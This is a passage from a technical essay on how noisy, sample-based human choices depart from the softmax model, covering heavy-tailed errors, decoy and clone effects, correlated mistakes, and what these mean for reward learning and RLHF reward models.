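With t = 1 and n = 30, the solution is the 92.5% given earlier, compared with 99.7% for 15 memories of each road. If she starts with 15 of each, her memories of the worse road gradually disappear until she overrates that road often enough to replace the ones she loses. The numbers settle at about 28 memories of the better road and two of the worse.

| Gap in standard deviations (t) | Mistakes, 15 memories of each | Mistakes in the steady state | Memories of the worse road in the steady state |
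|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 7.5% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.000002% | 3.0% | 0.9 |
| 4 | practically never | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| 8 | practically never | 0.4% | 0.1 |

For large gaps, the error rate is about z²/(nt²), where z is the number inside Φ. Since z grows very slowly, the error rate falls a little more slowly than 1/t². More memories help just as little. With 300 memories instead of 30 and a gap of one standard deviation, she still takes the worse road 1.6% of the time.

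The last column shows a weakness of the model. Once the gap reaches about two standard deviations, the steady state contains less than one memory of the worse road. Danenberg and Spiegler present fractional memories as an approximation, but the model's predictions at the far end of the tail depend on them. A person with no memory of a road might avoid it, or try it out of curiosity.

Danenberg and Spiegler also consider a more careful person, who starts with modest expectations of both options and trusts a small sample less. She can end up choosing one of two equally good options about nine times in ten, because she never gathers enough evidence to trust the other. A softmax learner would mistake this habit for a clear preference.

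People may also rely on the experiences of others with similar tastes, which can lead someone with a larger utility gap to make more mistakes than someone with a smaller one. Suppose everyone choosing between two hotels consults 30 earlier guests from their own group. In the first group, half the people have a gap of 0.2 standard deviations and half have a gap of 1.0. In the second, half have a gap of 1.1 and half have a gap of 3. Almost everyone in the second group stays at the better hotel, so its members hear little about the worse one. As a result, people with a gap of 1.1 choose the better hotel only 90% of the time, while people with a gap of 1.0 choose it 98% of the time. A learner that assumes the same β for everyone would conclude that the people with a gap of 1.0 have almost twice the gap of the people with 1.1.

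### Heavy tails in people's estimates

Since choices between two options reveal so little about the shape of the noise, psychologists have looked for heavy tails in sequences of estimates and response times. Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise*, looked for two patterns in the same data:

- **Heavy-tailed changes.** Most changes from one response to the next are small, but a few are far larger than a normal distribution allows.
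- **1/f noise.** Slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, roughly in inverse proportion to their frequency, so each response is related to many earlier ones.

Common models produce either heavy-tailed changes or long-range correlation, but not both. A Lévy flight, a random walk with occasional huge steps, has heavy-tailed changes but no long-range correlation. Fractional Brownian motion can have the correlation, but its changes are normally distributed.

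In the first experiment, ten people typed the names of animals as they came to mind, for up to an hour or 1,024 names. Zhu and colleagues analysed the time between successive names. In the second, people heard beeps at intervals of a third of a second, one second or three seconds, then tried to press a key at the same intervals about a thousand times. The researchers analysed the 30 of 37 participants who produced more than 512 estimates, and left out estimates longer than three times the target, which might have been rests.

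Both patterns appeared in nine of the ten people who named animals and in 17 of the 30 who estimated time. Zhu and colleagues then compared three local samplers as possible explanations for these patterns. Two were the basic method and the version with several chains described earlier. The third was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the sampler momentum so that it travels further in one direction.

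For time estimates, the sampler with several chains was the best fit for 28 of the 30 people. For animal names, it did about as well as the basic method, and both did far better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. That comparison depends partly on how samples turn into response times. When Zhu and colleagues assumed that the time between names depended on how far the sampler had travelled, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better but still came last.

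None of this evidence comes from choices between options, so applying it to the commuter is an inference. Heavy-tailed changes in a sequence of estimates don't imply heavy-tailed errors in a single choice. The sampler with several chains can make occasional large jumps even when it draws from a normal distribution, but each sample taken alone is still normally distributed once the starting point has lost its influence. A commuter who chooses from one such sample makes mistakes at the rate Φ(−Δ/σ), which has a thin tail.

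But Sanborn and colleagues note that jumps as large as people's may require sampling from a distribution that is itself heavy-tailed. In that case, her mistakes would have a heavy tail too. We can't tell which is right from the time estimates alone.

### What one blatant mistake does to a softmax fit

If blatant mistakes are more common than softmax predicts, they strongly affect what a learner infers. Under softmax, a wrong choice lowers the log-likelihood by ln(1 + exp(βΔ)), which is close to βΔ when the gap Δ is large. The learner can reduce this penalty by shrinking its estimate of the gap or by lowering β.

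Suppose a learner is calibrating β on pairs of roads whose gaps it knows. It sees 100 choices with a gap of 1, of which 84 are right, and 100 choices with a gap of 10. If all the choices with a gap of 10 are right, the best-fitting β is 1.66. One mistake among them lowers it to 1.05, and two lower it to 0.65. If the learner then used 0.65 for a new pair of roads with a gap of 1, it would estimate the gap at 2.6.

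If the learner instead knows β and has to estimate the large gap, one mistake in 100 choices leads it to estimate a gap of 2.8 when the true gap is 10.

Statisticians know this as a weakness of logistic regression. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression*, prove that adding severe outliers to a data set drives the estimated coefficients towards zero and never towards infinity. According to *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011), 2p such outliers are enough to make the coefficients of a model with p features arbitrarily small. But the outliers have to be extreme, so a learner that only sees options with moderate gaps is at less risk. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, finds that the usual estimates can mislead when the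 data contain wrongly recorded responses or extreme feature values, and proposes a more robust method.

Some reward learners allow for blatant mistakes directly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which learned rewards from people's choices between short video clips, adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula because raters make errors at a constant rate even when the reward difference is extreme. If a person chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise follows softmax, then

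P(better option) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) + ε/2

and a mistake never costs more than ln(2/ε). With ε = 2%, the learner in the calibration example would estimate β at 1.71 despite the one blatant mistake.

The adjustment can also overcorrect. With ε = 10%, the formula never predicts more than 95% correct choices. But a commuter who averages four days, with normally distributed differences between the roads, takes the better road 97.7% of the time at a gap of 2. Because that is above the 95% limit, the learner would have to infer an infinite gap. A constant ε doesn't match heavy-tailed sampling exactly either, because the error rate under that sampling keeps falling slowly as the gap grows.

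### When the order of the options changes

A softmax learner overestimates large gaps when the tails are thin and underestimates them when the tails are heavy. The table shows the gaps it would infer from the two sampling columns of the first table, given unlimited data and a β chosen so that it infers a gap of 1 correctly.

| True gap | Inferred gap, normal differences | Inferred gap, heavy-tailed differences |
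|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 3.4 |

As before, the learner still ranks the roads correctly if every pair shares the same tail and it sees each pair equally often. But *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a single score per option can reproduce all the observed log-odds only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Neither kind of sampling noise in the table meets this condition, so the distortion is more than a change of units. With heavy tails, for example, two steps of one unit each give log-odds of 4.06 in total, but a direct comparison across the same two units gives 3.83.

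When no set of scores fits the choice probabilities exactly, the fitted scores are a compromise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry fit minimizes the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. KL divergence heavily penalizes errors on near-certain choices. Predicting 99.99% when the true figure is 99% adds about seven times as much to the divergence as predicting 80% when the true figure is 84%. The fit may therefore sacrifice accuracy on close choices to avoid giving blatant mistakes too low a probability.

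A learner that sees only some of the pairs can rank the options in the wrong order. In an earlier example with normal noise, the learner overestimated one large gap relative to two smaller gaps that were larger in total. Heavy-tailed noise produces the opposite error. Suppose road B is 50 minutes slower than road A, road C is 20 minutes slower than A, and road D is 20 minutes slower than C. If the learner sees only choices between A and B, A and C, and C and D, it puts B's reward 6.9 below A's and D's reward 7.7 below A's. It therefore ranks B above D, although B is ten minutes slower.

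Rewards built from features can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the commuter values a unit of time and a unit of scenery equally. Half her choices are between roads that differ by 5 units of time, and the other half are between roads that differ by 1 unit of scenery. If the noise in her choices is heavy-tailed, the learner gives time only 68% of the weight it gives scenery. It would then recommend a road that is 1 unit more scenic over one that is 1.4 units faster.

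Rare slips can also determine how the learner ranks two options when it has seen each compared only with a much worse one. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that when some preferences are nearly certain, small changes in them can greatly change what Bradley–Terry predicts for other pairs. Suppose the commuter chooses 1,000 times between the valley road and a dirt track, and 1,000 times between the hill road and the same track. If she takes the track once in the first set and five times in the second, the learner predicts that she would choose the valley road over the hill road 83% of the time. But if she slips at random on 0.3% of mornings, whichever roads she is choosing between, those counts contain no information about which road is better. More data of the same kind would lead the learner to rate the two roads as equal, even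 if the valley road were half an hour faster.

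## Choices among three or more options and between similar ones

Most of the commuter's choices so far have been between two roads. When she has three or more to choose from, it also matters which roads tend to be good on the same days.

### A copy of one option

Suppose the valley road is faster in dry weather, the hill road is faster in wet weather, and half of all days are wet. The two roads are equally good on average. The commuter imagines one day and takes the road that would be faster on it, so she takes each road half the time. Then the city opens a second hill road beside the first, and the two hill roads are equally fast every day. She still takes the valley road if she imagines a dry day, but if she imagines a wet day, she picks one of the hill roads at random. She therefore takes the valley road 50% of the time and each hill road 25% of the time.

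All three roads have the same utility, so softmax gives each a one-third chance of being chosen. In the sampling model, opening the copy of the hill road raises the ratio of the probability of choosing the valley road to that of choosing the original hill road from 1 to 2, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

This happens because she judges all the roads on the same imagined day. If she imagined a separate day for each road, the three would be interchangeable and she would choose each a third of the time, as under softmax.

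The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the three roads have equal utility and her errors about them are normal with the same spread. Her error about the valley road is independent of the other two, while her errors about the hill roads have a correlation of ρ. Then

P(valley) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π

| Correlation between errors about the hill roads | Share taking the valley road |
|---|---|
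| 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 38.5% |
| 0.9 | 44.9% |
| 0.99 | 48.4% |
| 1 | 50% |

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, with an example about two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) proposed one response, the attribute rule. As Bobu and colleagues describe it, a person first picks an attribute, with a probability proportional to its value, then picks an option that has it. If the attributes are "fast in dry weather" and "fast in wet weather", and she values them equally, the rule gives the same 50%, 25% and 25% as imagining one day.

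### Why only the Gumbel curve satisfies Luce's rule

The commuter can break Luce's rule when three roads are open, even if she draws separate memories for each road. Averages of memories usually have roughly normal errors, but Yellott proved that the rule holds in this case only if the errors are Gumbel.

That departure is small, however. Suppose the commuter takes the valley road over the hill road 84% of the time, and a third road is exactly as good as the hill road. When all three are open, she takes the valley road 74.5% of the time with independent normal errors and 72.6% with softmax. It would take about 2,000 choices for that difference to reach two standard errors. Sharing samples has a much larger effect, raising the valley road's share of choices from 33% to 50% in the example with the copied hill road.

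Yellott also gives a reason why the Gumbel curve is special. Suppose someone can choose coffee, tea or milk, and the menu then grows to k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that her chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. If every serving has its own independent error, only the Gumbel curve guarantees this. The largest of k Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single one, shifted up by ln(k)/β, so every drink gets the same boost. The largest of k normal errors varies less than a single one, so differences in utility matter more. With normal errors, a person who chooses coffee over tea 84% of the time would choose coffee about 96% of the time from ten cups of each.

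Someone who judges identical cups on the same imagined sip does not have this problem, because the ten cups do equally well in every sample. Researchers can therefore distinguish shared samples from softmax by copying only some of the options, but not by copying every option the same number of times.

Yellott conjectured that choices among three options would also identify other error distributions, but gave a counterexample in a later note. The result about the Gumbel curve still holds.

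### Spreading the same memories over more roads

A longer menu can also make a person's judgments noisier. Suppose the commuter can recall eight journeys in total, and that a memory of one road tells her nothing about the others. With two roads open, she recalls four journeys on each and takes the valley road 84% of the time. Now add two roads that are an hour slower. If she divides her memories equally among the four, she has two for each, and her chance of taking the valley road falls to

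Φ(√2 × 1 / 2) = 76%

She almost never takes either of the slow roads, so the share of mornings she takes the hill road rises from 16% to 24%. A softmax learner that keeps β at 1.67 would infer that the valley road's advantage had shrunk from 1 unit to about 0.7.

She would do better to ignore the slow roads, if she knew in advance which they were. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2021), in *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models*, ask how many options a person should examine when she knows nothing about them beforehand and must divide a fixed amount of sampling time before seeing any evidence. They define her capacity C as her total time multiplied by the variance of the options' values and divided by the variance of the noise. If the values are normally distributed and she examines M options equally, her expected gain over choosing at random is proportional to

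e(M) / √(1 + M/C)

where e(M) is the average of the largest of M standard normal draws. Examining more options raises e(M), because the best of them is likely to be better. But it also leaves less time for each, which raises the denominator.

When capacity C is small, the gain is proportional to e(M)/√M, which is 0.40 for two options, 0.49 for three, 0.52 for five and 0.49 for ten. The gain is largest with five options, and Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote find that this holds at low capacity whatever the distribution of values. Examining anywhere from three to ten options still loses less than 7% of the possible gain. At high capacity, the best number of options grows more slowly than C. With normally distributed values and a capacity of 100, the formula gives about 50.

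If the commuter considers the same five of the twenty roads every morning, a reward learner that assumes she chose from all twenty will give the other fifteen very low rewards, even though she may never have thought about them.

### When adding an option helps another

Regularity is a weaker condition than IIA. It requires only that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing any existing option. Softmax satisfies it because a new option lowers the probability of choosing each of the others.

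Choices based on shared samples can violate IIA but still satisfy regularity, provided the menu does not affect which outcomes the person imagines or how she values them. Each set of imagined days then gives every road a fixed value. If the valley road comes out best among three roads on those days, it also comes out best among any two that include it. Adding a road therefore cannot make the valley road win more often. Economists call any such model a random utility model.

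Splitting a fixed number of memories breaks regularity, because adding new roads changes how much the commuter recalls about the old ones. The hill road's share could rise from 16% to 24% in this way.

The best-known violation of regularity is the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *Decoy Effect and Violation of Betweenness in Risky Decision Making*, discuss an experiment that Mohr, Heekeren and Rieskamp published in 2017. One of its problems used these gambles:

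- The competitor pays €80 with probability 20%.
- The target pays €20 with probability 80%.
- The decoy pays €20 with probability 70%.
- The filler pays €20 with probability 20%.

The target dominates the decoy, but the competitor does not. Across the experiment, adding a decoy made people choose the target significantly more often, while adding a filler made no significant difference. No random utility model can produce the decoy's effect.

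Nobandegani and colleagues explain it with a sampler that over-represents extreme outcomes, much like the utility-weighted sampling described earlier. Their simulated person draws four samples to compare two gambles, then compares the winner with the remaining gamble. The order of the comparisons determines whether a decoy helps. Suppose, for illustration, that the target beats the competitor 50% of the time and the decoy 90%, and the decoy beats the competitor 40%.

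If the target takes part in the first comparison, it has to win twice to be chosen. This happens 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time, which is less than its 50% without the decoy. If the competitor and the decoy meet first, the target needs to win only once, and 40% of the time it faces the weaker opponent. Its probability is then

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%

Nobandegani and colleagues prove that only the second order can produce the effect, and they assume that people start with the competitor and the decoy 98% of the time. They cite eye-tracking evidence that people compare options in pairs, but their argument for starting with this pair is that the effect requires it. Their sampler draws the target's and the decoy's outcomes separately, so if it settles ties at random, it would choose the decoy over the target about 31% of the time when offered only those two. People choose plainly dominated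 gambles far less often.

*Random Choice and Learning* (Natenzon, 2019) explains decoys without any fixed order of comparisons. In its model, the Bayesian probit, a person has imperfect information about the options, finds some pairs easier to compare than others, and draws the best conclusions she can. Suppose she starts out believing that the values of three roads come independently from the same normal distribution. She then learns only that road T is better than the decoy, road D, which is very similar to it. She should now expect T to be 0.56 standard deviations above average, and she should still expect road C to be average, so she takes T. Without D, she might have chosen either T or C.

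Her estimate of T depends on the menu because D provides information about T, so the model is not a random utility model. Natenzon shows that it can produce both the attraction effect and the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a new one makes it the middle of the range. An analyst can also use the model to recover stable preferences from choices that vary with the menu. If adding the decoy led the person to choose T more often, a softmax learner would instead treat this as evidence that she values T more.

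### Value normalization as a rival explanation

Longer menus could also change choices through the way the brain represents value. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, study value normalization, in which the brain divides each option's value by a factor that depends on the whole menu. If the value of option x is v(x) and the factor for menu A is F(A), the person chooses the option with the largest

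v(x) / F(A) + ε

where ε is an independent Gumbel error. This is softmax with β = 1/F(A), so every menu has its own rationality coefficient.

Many studies set F(A) to a constant plus the sum of the values on the menu. Suppose the constant is negligible, the valley road has a value of 12 and the hill road 10, and the commuter takes the hill road 16% of the time. Adding a road with a value of 8 raises the sum from 22 to 30, so all the log-odds shrink by 27%. She now takes the hill road 21% of the time and the new road 6% of the time. Adding a worse option has made her more likely to take the hill road, which violates regularity.

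Normalization therefore has much the same effect as splitting a fixed number of memories among the options. But in this version of normalization, the loss of accuracy depends on the added options' values, whereas with an equal split of memories it depends on how many options are added.

But normalization cannot explain the copied hill road. If the commuter takes the valley road and the hill road equally often, the two must have the same value. Dividing equal values by the same factor leaves them equal, so normalization gives each of the three roads a third, exactly as softmax does. It also cannot make a target more popular than a competitor that people preferred before the decoy was added, because it can only strengthen or weaken a preference.

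### Pairs whose payoffs move together

Similarity affects choices between two options as well. Andraszewicz and Rieskamp (2013), in *Why and How to Measure the Association between Choice Options*, propose to measure how closely the payoffs of options A and B move together by their standardized covariance,

σ* = 2 cov(A, B) / (σ²_A + σ²_B)

which is 1 when the difference between the payoffs never changes and 0 when they are unrelated. Rearranging the formula gives the spread that the sampling model needs:

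σ² = (σ²_A + σ²_B)(1 − σ*)

When payoffs move together, σ falls and the better option becomes easier to identify, as in the example of parallel roads slowed by the same traffic. Suppose one coin toss settles two gambles. Gamble A pays 60 on heads and 40 on tails. If gamble B pays 70 on heads and 10 on tails, σ* is 0.6 and σ is 20. If B's payoffs are swapped, σ* is −0.6 and σ is 40. A is better by 10 on average in both cases.

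A person who imagines four tosses and adds up the payoffs chooses A 81% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. A softmax learner with a fixed β would infer that A's advantage is almost twice as large in the first case. If she imagines only one toss, she chooses A half the time in both cases, because each gamble pays more than the other on one side of the coin. In this example, the covariance therefore affects her choices only if she imagines more than one toss.

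Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Andraszewicz (2015), in *How outcome dependencies affect decisions under risk*, tested whether people's choices between two gambles depend on covariance, or how the gambles' payoffs move together. They ran two experiments, with 39 and 24 people, using pairs of gambles that differed in covariance. In both experiments, choice proportions depended on the covariance, consistent with the prediction that higher covariance makes a choice easier. They call this the covariance effect.

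The experiments were small, but softmax over fixed utilities predicts no covariance effect. Decision field theory predicts one because it compares payoffs event by event. Regret theory, in which a person considers how much she would regret each choice if the other option paid more, also predicts one. The version that Andraszewicz and Rieskamp simulate applies a softmax rule to total regret and does not require mental sampling. The covariance effect is therefore good evidence that people compare payoffs within events, but weaker evidence that they sample those events.

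Andraszewicz and Rieskamp also point out that researchers can vary covariance by accident. Among the pairs of gambles they generated, σ* reached 0.99 when the expected values differed by 10 points but only 0.89 when they differed by 30. An experiment that changes this gap may therefore change the covariance too, and a learner would attribute the combined effect to the gap alone.

### Similar routes and the rewards a robot infers

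When the menu has two hill roads, the commuter takes the valley road twice as often as either of them. A softmax learner infers from these choices that the valley road is better by ln(2)/β, although all three roads are equally good. With β = 1.67, this error is 0.42 units, or about four minutes of travel time. With ten identical hill roads, it grows to 1.4 units.

Bobu and colleagues tested whether people treat similar routes as separate options. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention test. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right. The other had the same left path but three similar paths on the right. The first group chose the left path 47.5% of the time. Given that rate, softmax predicts that the second group would choose it 23% of the time, but they chose it 41% of the time. With only 37 people in the second group,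 the 95% interval is about 25% to 56%, which only narrowly excludes the softmax prediction. The paths had no uncertain payoffs, so the result is evidence against IIA but doesn't show that anyone was sampling.

The alternative model, LESS, divides each path's softmax weight by the density of similar paths around it. Three near copies together then get roughly one path's weight, and the predicted share for the left path stays at 47.5%.

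When a robot learns from demonstrations, the density of similar paths affects how much it learns from each one. If a person demonstrates a path that resembles many others, softmax gives it a low probability even under the correct reward, because many good alternatives share the probability. The robot therefore learns too little from that path, and it learns too much from an unusual one. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, each model inferred the reward better when the demonstrations came from that same model.

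Tests with a real robot arm gave mixed results. Twelve people showed the arm how to carry a coffee mug, and the researchers repeated the inference with different random sets of alternative paths. In two of the three tasks, LESS gave more consistent estimates than softmax when it learned from one demonstration at a time, but less consistent ones when it learned from all twelve at once. Softmax may have been consistent there because a few unusual demonstrations dominated its estimates every time. Nobody knew the users' true rewards, so these tests do not show which model was more accurate.

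### IIA in learning from human feedback

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* that the same problem can reverse a ranking when people choose among several responses from a language model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model fitted to people's choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer informative responses, 40% prefer concise ones, and everyone is indifferent between responses of the same kind. If people choose among two informative responses and one concise one, each informative response gets 30% of the choices and the concise one gets 40%. A softmax reward model fitted to these choices scores concise responses higher. If it is fitted to choices between one response of each kind, it correctly scores informative responses higher.

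Here the inconsistency comes from differences between people, but the mathematics is the same as for one commuter who imagines a dry day 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the totals cannot tell the two cases apart.

Xu and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that a language model trained on enough such data can end up producing almost only the less popular kind of response. This happens whenever the popular kind's average share of the responses, on menus that contain both kinds, is larger than the share of people who prefer it. For example, if the original model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and menus have four responses, the popular kind's average share on those menus is 66%, which exceeds the 60% of people who prefer it. With two responses, its share is always 50%, so the failure doesn't occur if a majority prefers it.

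They also tested this with a reward model and the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote mostly concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators and chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each training example had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, because the three GPT-4 answers split the 70% and got about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The test used one question and no human annotators, but the arithmetic does not depend on either.

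Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice among three or more options into several choices between pairs, though they warn that this may have other flaws. If this means recording that the chosen response beat each of the others, the bias remains. In the example with two informative responses, the concise one would be recorded as beating each of them 40 times and losing to each 30 times.

Some learning methods can still go wrong when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning is meant to make a language model produce each kind of response as often as people prefer it, and it uses the model's own probabilities as softmax weights. In one example by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer a kind of response that can take ten forms, and 40% prefer a kind that can take N forms. When trained on pairs, the method learns to make each response of the first kind 1.5 times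 as probable as each response of the second. The first kind's total probability is therefore 15/(15 + N), which is 60% when N is 10 but only 13% when N is 100. Because long answers can usually take more forms than short ones, the method would favour long answers.

### Clones in comparisons between pairs

Standard reward learning can also go wrong with pairwise choices if some responses have more near copies in the data than others. Suppose people prefer response A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. One person who imagines a single state of the world for each choice could also produce these rates. With 100 choices between each pair, A wins 115 times, B 110 times and C 75 times, so Bradley–Terry ranks A first. If we add an exact copy of C, A gains 55 wins and B gains 70, which puts B ahead by 180 to 170 even though people still prefer A to B 60% of the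 time.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the usual Bradley–Terry fit, with a penalty for large rewards, is not robust to near copies of responses. With enough choices from one person who follows softmax, the problem disappears, because the unpenalized fit converges to the true rewards whichever responses the data contain. That guarantee does not hold when the choices come from a mixed group of people or from a person who chooses by mental sampling.

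Procaccia and colleagues address this by weighting each response by the fraction of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near copies then split the weight that a single response would get, and when the responses are evenly spread, the method gives the same result as the standard fit. In the example with C and its copy, giving each half of C's original weight restores the weighted totals of 115 for A and 110 for B. They prove that with this weighting, small changes in the set of responses cause only small changes in the learned rewards, provided people value similar responses similarly.

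They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris that emphasized food, art or romance, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared about different topics. After they added near copies, the topic that the standard method rewarded most changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards stayed about the same. They designed the example to show the problem and do not claim to know how common near copies are in real data.

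The added response doesn't have to be a copy to change the result. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which RLHF almost always produced the majority's favourite of two options, but switched almost entirely to the other when a third was added to the data. Independence of irrelevant alternatives here applies to the learning method, not the person, and means that a third option should not change how the method ranks the first two. A voting method called maximal lotteries kept the majority's favourite in both cases.

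Weighting by similarity also requires the right measure of similarity. Procaccia and colleagues use the distance between numerical representations of the texts, and Bobu and colleagues use the distance between features of the paths. For a person who chooses by mental sampling, two options are similar if they do well and badly in the same imagined situations. Two roads on opposite sides of the city may be similar in this sense because they flood on the same days, while two that run side by side may be very different if only one crosses the railway.

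## Mistakes that repeat because samples are reused

Two choices can be similar because the person made both from the same imagined days, just as two roads can be similar because they do well on the same imagined days. If the commuter recalls the same four days on Monday and Tuesday, she repeats any mistake she made on Monday. Her chance of taking the slower hill road on any given morning is still 16%, but if she keeps reusing those days, a single draw determines her choice every morning. Her chance of taking the hill road ten mornings in a row is therefore also 16%, compared with about one in 100 million if she drew fresh samples each morning.

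Softmax learners usually rule this out when they combine choices. For a candidate reward r, they multiply the probabilities of the separate choices:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

If the person makes all n choices from one sample s, the correct expression averages over the samples she might have drawn:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Σₛ P(s) × P(c₁ | r, s) × … × P(cₙ | r, s)

The choices are independent only given s, which the learner doesn't observe. The two expressions can therefore give the same probability for each choice on its own but different probabilities for the whole record. Checking only how often the person takes each road won't reveal the problem.

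### How one sample comes to serve many choices

The simplest form of reuse is to keep a scene in mind. A person who pictures a rainy morning while answering one question about roads will probably still be picturing it when she answers the next. Reuse can also be partial. If one vivid day is always among the four that the commuter recalls, and the other three are new each morning, her choices on any two mornings correlate at about 0.12. If two of the four days are always the same, the correlation is about 0.28.

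She can also forget the days and remember only her conclusion. Suppose she has estimated how much time the valley road saves on the way to the station. Later she chooses between two longer routes, one using the valley road and the other the hill road. She recalls her first estimate and adds a new one for the rest of the journey. If the two estimates are equally noisy, the errors in her first and second judgments have a correlation of 0.71. When the options are equally good each time, her two choices favour the same road 75% of the time, compared with 50% if she had started afresh.

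Local sampling produces correlated errors even when the person draws a new sample each time, because each sample starts near the last. Suppose the commuter bases each choice on one imagined day, and each imagined day has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before. If the roads are equally good, she repeats the previous morning's choice about 80% of the time. This correlation fades as the choices get further apart, whereas a scene or conclusion that she keeps can affect the last answer as much as the first.

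### One rule for seven answers

The clearest evidence that people answer several questions from one sample comes from experiments on category learning. Vul and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Goodman and colleagues reanalysed how more than 100 people classified seven test items after learning from examples to sort objects into categories A and B.

Goodman and colleagues compared people's answers with those of an ideal reasoner, which gives every possible sorting rule a probability based on the examples. For each item, the reasoner adds up the probabilities of the rules that put it in category A. The share of people who put an item in category A matched this total almost perfectly.

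But the averages don't show how each person answered. Suppose two rules are equally probable and disagree about all seven items. The vote is tied on every item, so a person who followed it with independent noise on each item would be equally likely to produce any of the 128 possible answer patterns. A person who picked one rule and kept to it would produce one of only two patterns. In both cases, half of all people would put each item in category A, so the averages would be the same.

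The real patterns were much closer to the second case. A model that reproduced every average exactly but treated the seven answers as independent explained only 24% of the variation in how common each pattern was. Another model explained 85% by assuming that each person drew one rule in proportion to its probability, applied it, and made errors on about 9% of the items.

Another model, in which people search for a simple rule and memorize a few exceptions, did equally well, though it needed more parameters. The data therefore show that people kept to a rule, but are weaker evidence that they drew it at random from the ideal reasoner's probabilities. The task also didn't involve preferences. Participants had practised on the examples before the test, so they may have had longer to settle on a rule than someone imagining a day of traffic.

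### Recalling a conclusion instead of working it out again

In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) tested whether an error in one answer carries over to the next. Their 84 participants imagined that a friend was looking at a photograph and had mentioned one object in it, such as a table. They then estimated the probability that the photograph also contained an object beginning with C. Some saw only this question, while others saw it with typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain") or unlikely ones ("a cannon, a cow, a canoe"), followed by "or any other object beginning with C".

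The correct probability is the same in all three versions, but typical examples raised the estimates and unlikely ones lowered them. A local sampler would behave this way, because the examples give it a starting point. Someone who starts from a chair next thinks of other likely objects beginning with C, while someone who starts from a cannon soon drifts to objects that begin with other letters.

Everyone then answered a second question, without examples, about whether the photograph contained an object beginning with C or R. People who had seen the unlikely examples in the first question still gave lower estimates. The typical examples had no clear effect on the second answer here, but they did in a second experiment with 80 people.

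People's first and second answers also had a correlation of 0.64 in the first experiment. This correlation alone is weak evidence of sample reuse, because a person who knows that rooms with tables are full of objects should give high answers to both questions. The effect of the examples is better evidence, since the experimenters assigned them at random.

The second experiment also tested whether people carry over the objects they imagined or only the probability they reported. Dasgupta and colleagues had people memorize digits during one of the two questions, which should leave them less capacity for imagining objects. If people reuse the imagined objects, a distraction during the first question should weaken the carry-over, because there are fewer objects to reuse. If they reuse the reported probability, the same distraction should strengthen the carry-over, because an answer based on fewer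 objects depends more on the starting point. The carry-over was strongest when the distraction came during the first question, so Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that people mostly reuse the reported probability.

The carry-over largely disappeared when the second question did not contain the first, such as a question about T or R after one about C. The correlation between the two answers was about 0.15 for these questions and 0.41 for questions that overlapped. People also remembered the digits better during the second question if it overlapped with the first, which suggests that recalling an answer saved them effort. If they had instead started the second search where the first ended, it would have taken as much effort as the first.

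Some of these effects are weak, and several are statistically significant only in a one-sided test. But *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, by Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, reports three experiments that all support the conclusions that an earlier answer influences a later one only if the questions are related, and that people store a summary of what they inferred rather than all of it. The commuter's one unlucky estimate of the valley road would then affect every later decision that depends on it, but not unrelated decisions such as what to have for lunch.

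### How long mistakes last

If people reuse samples when they choose between gambles, they should give the same answer more often when less time has passed between repeats. The second experiment by Spicer and colleagues is useful here because it lasted longer than the first. Its 28 participants chose between the same 72 pairs of gambles twelve times, in three sessions on different days of one week. Two answers to the same question agreed 76% of the time.

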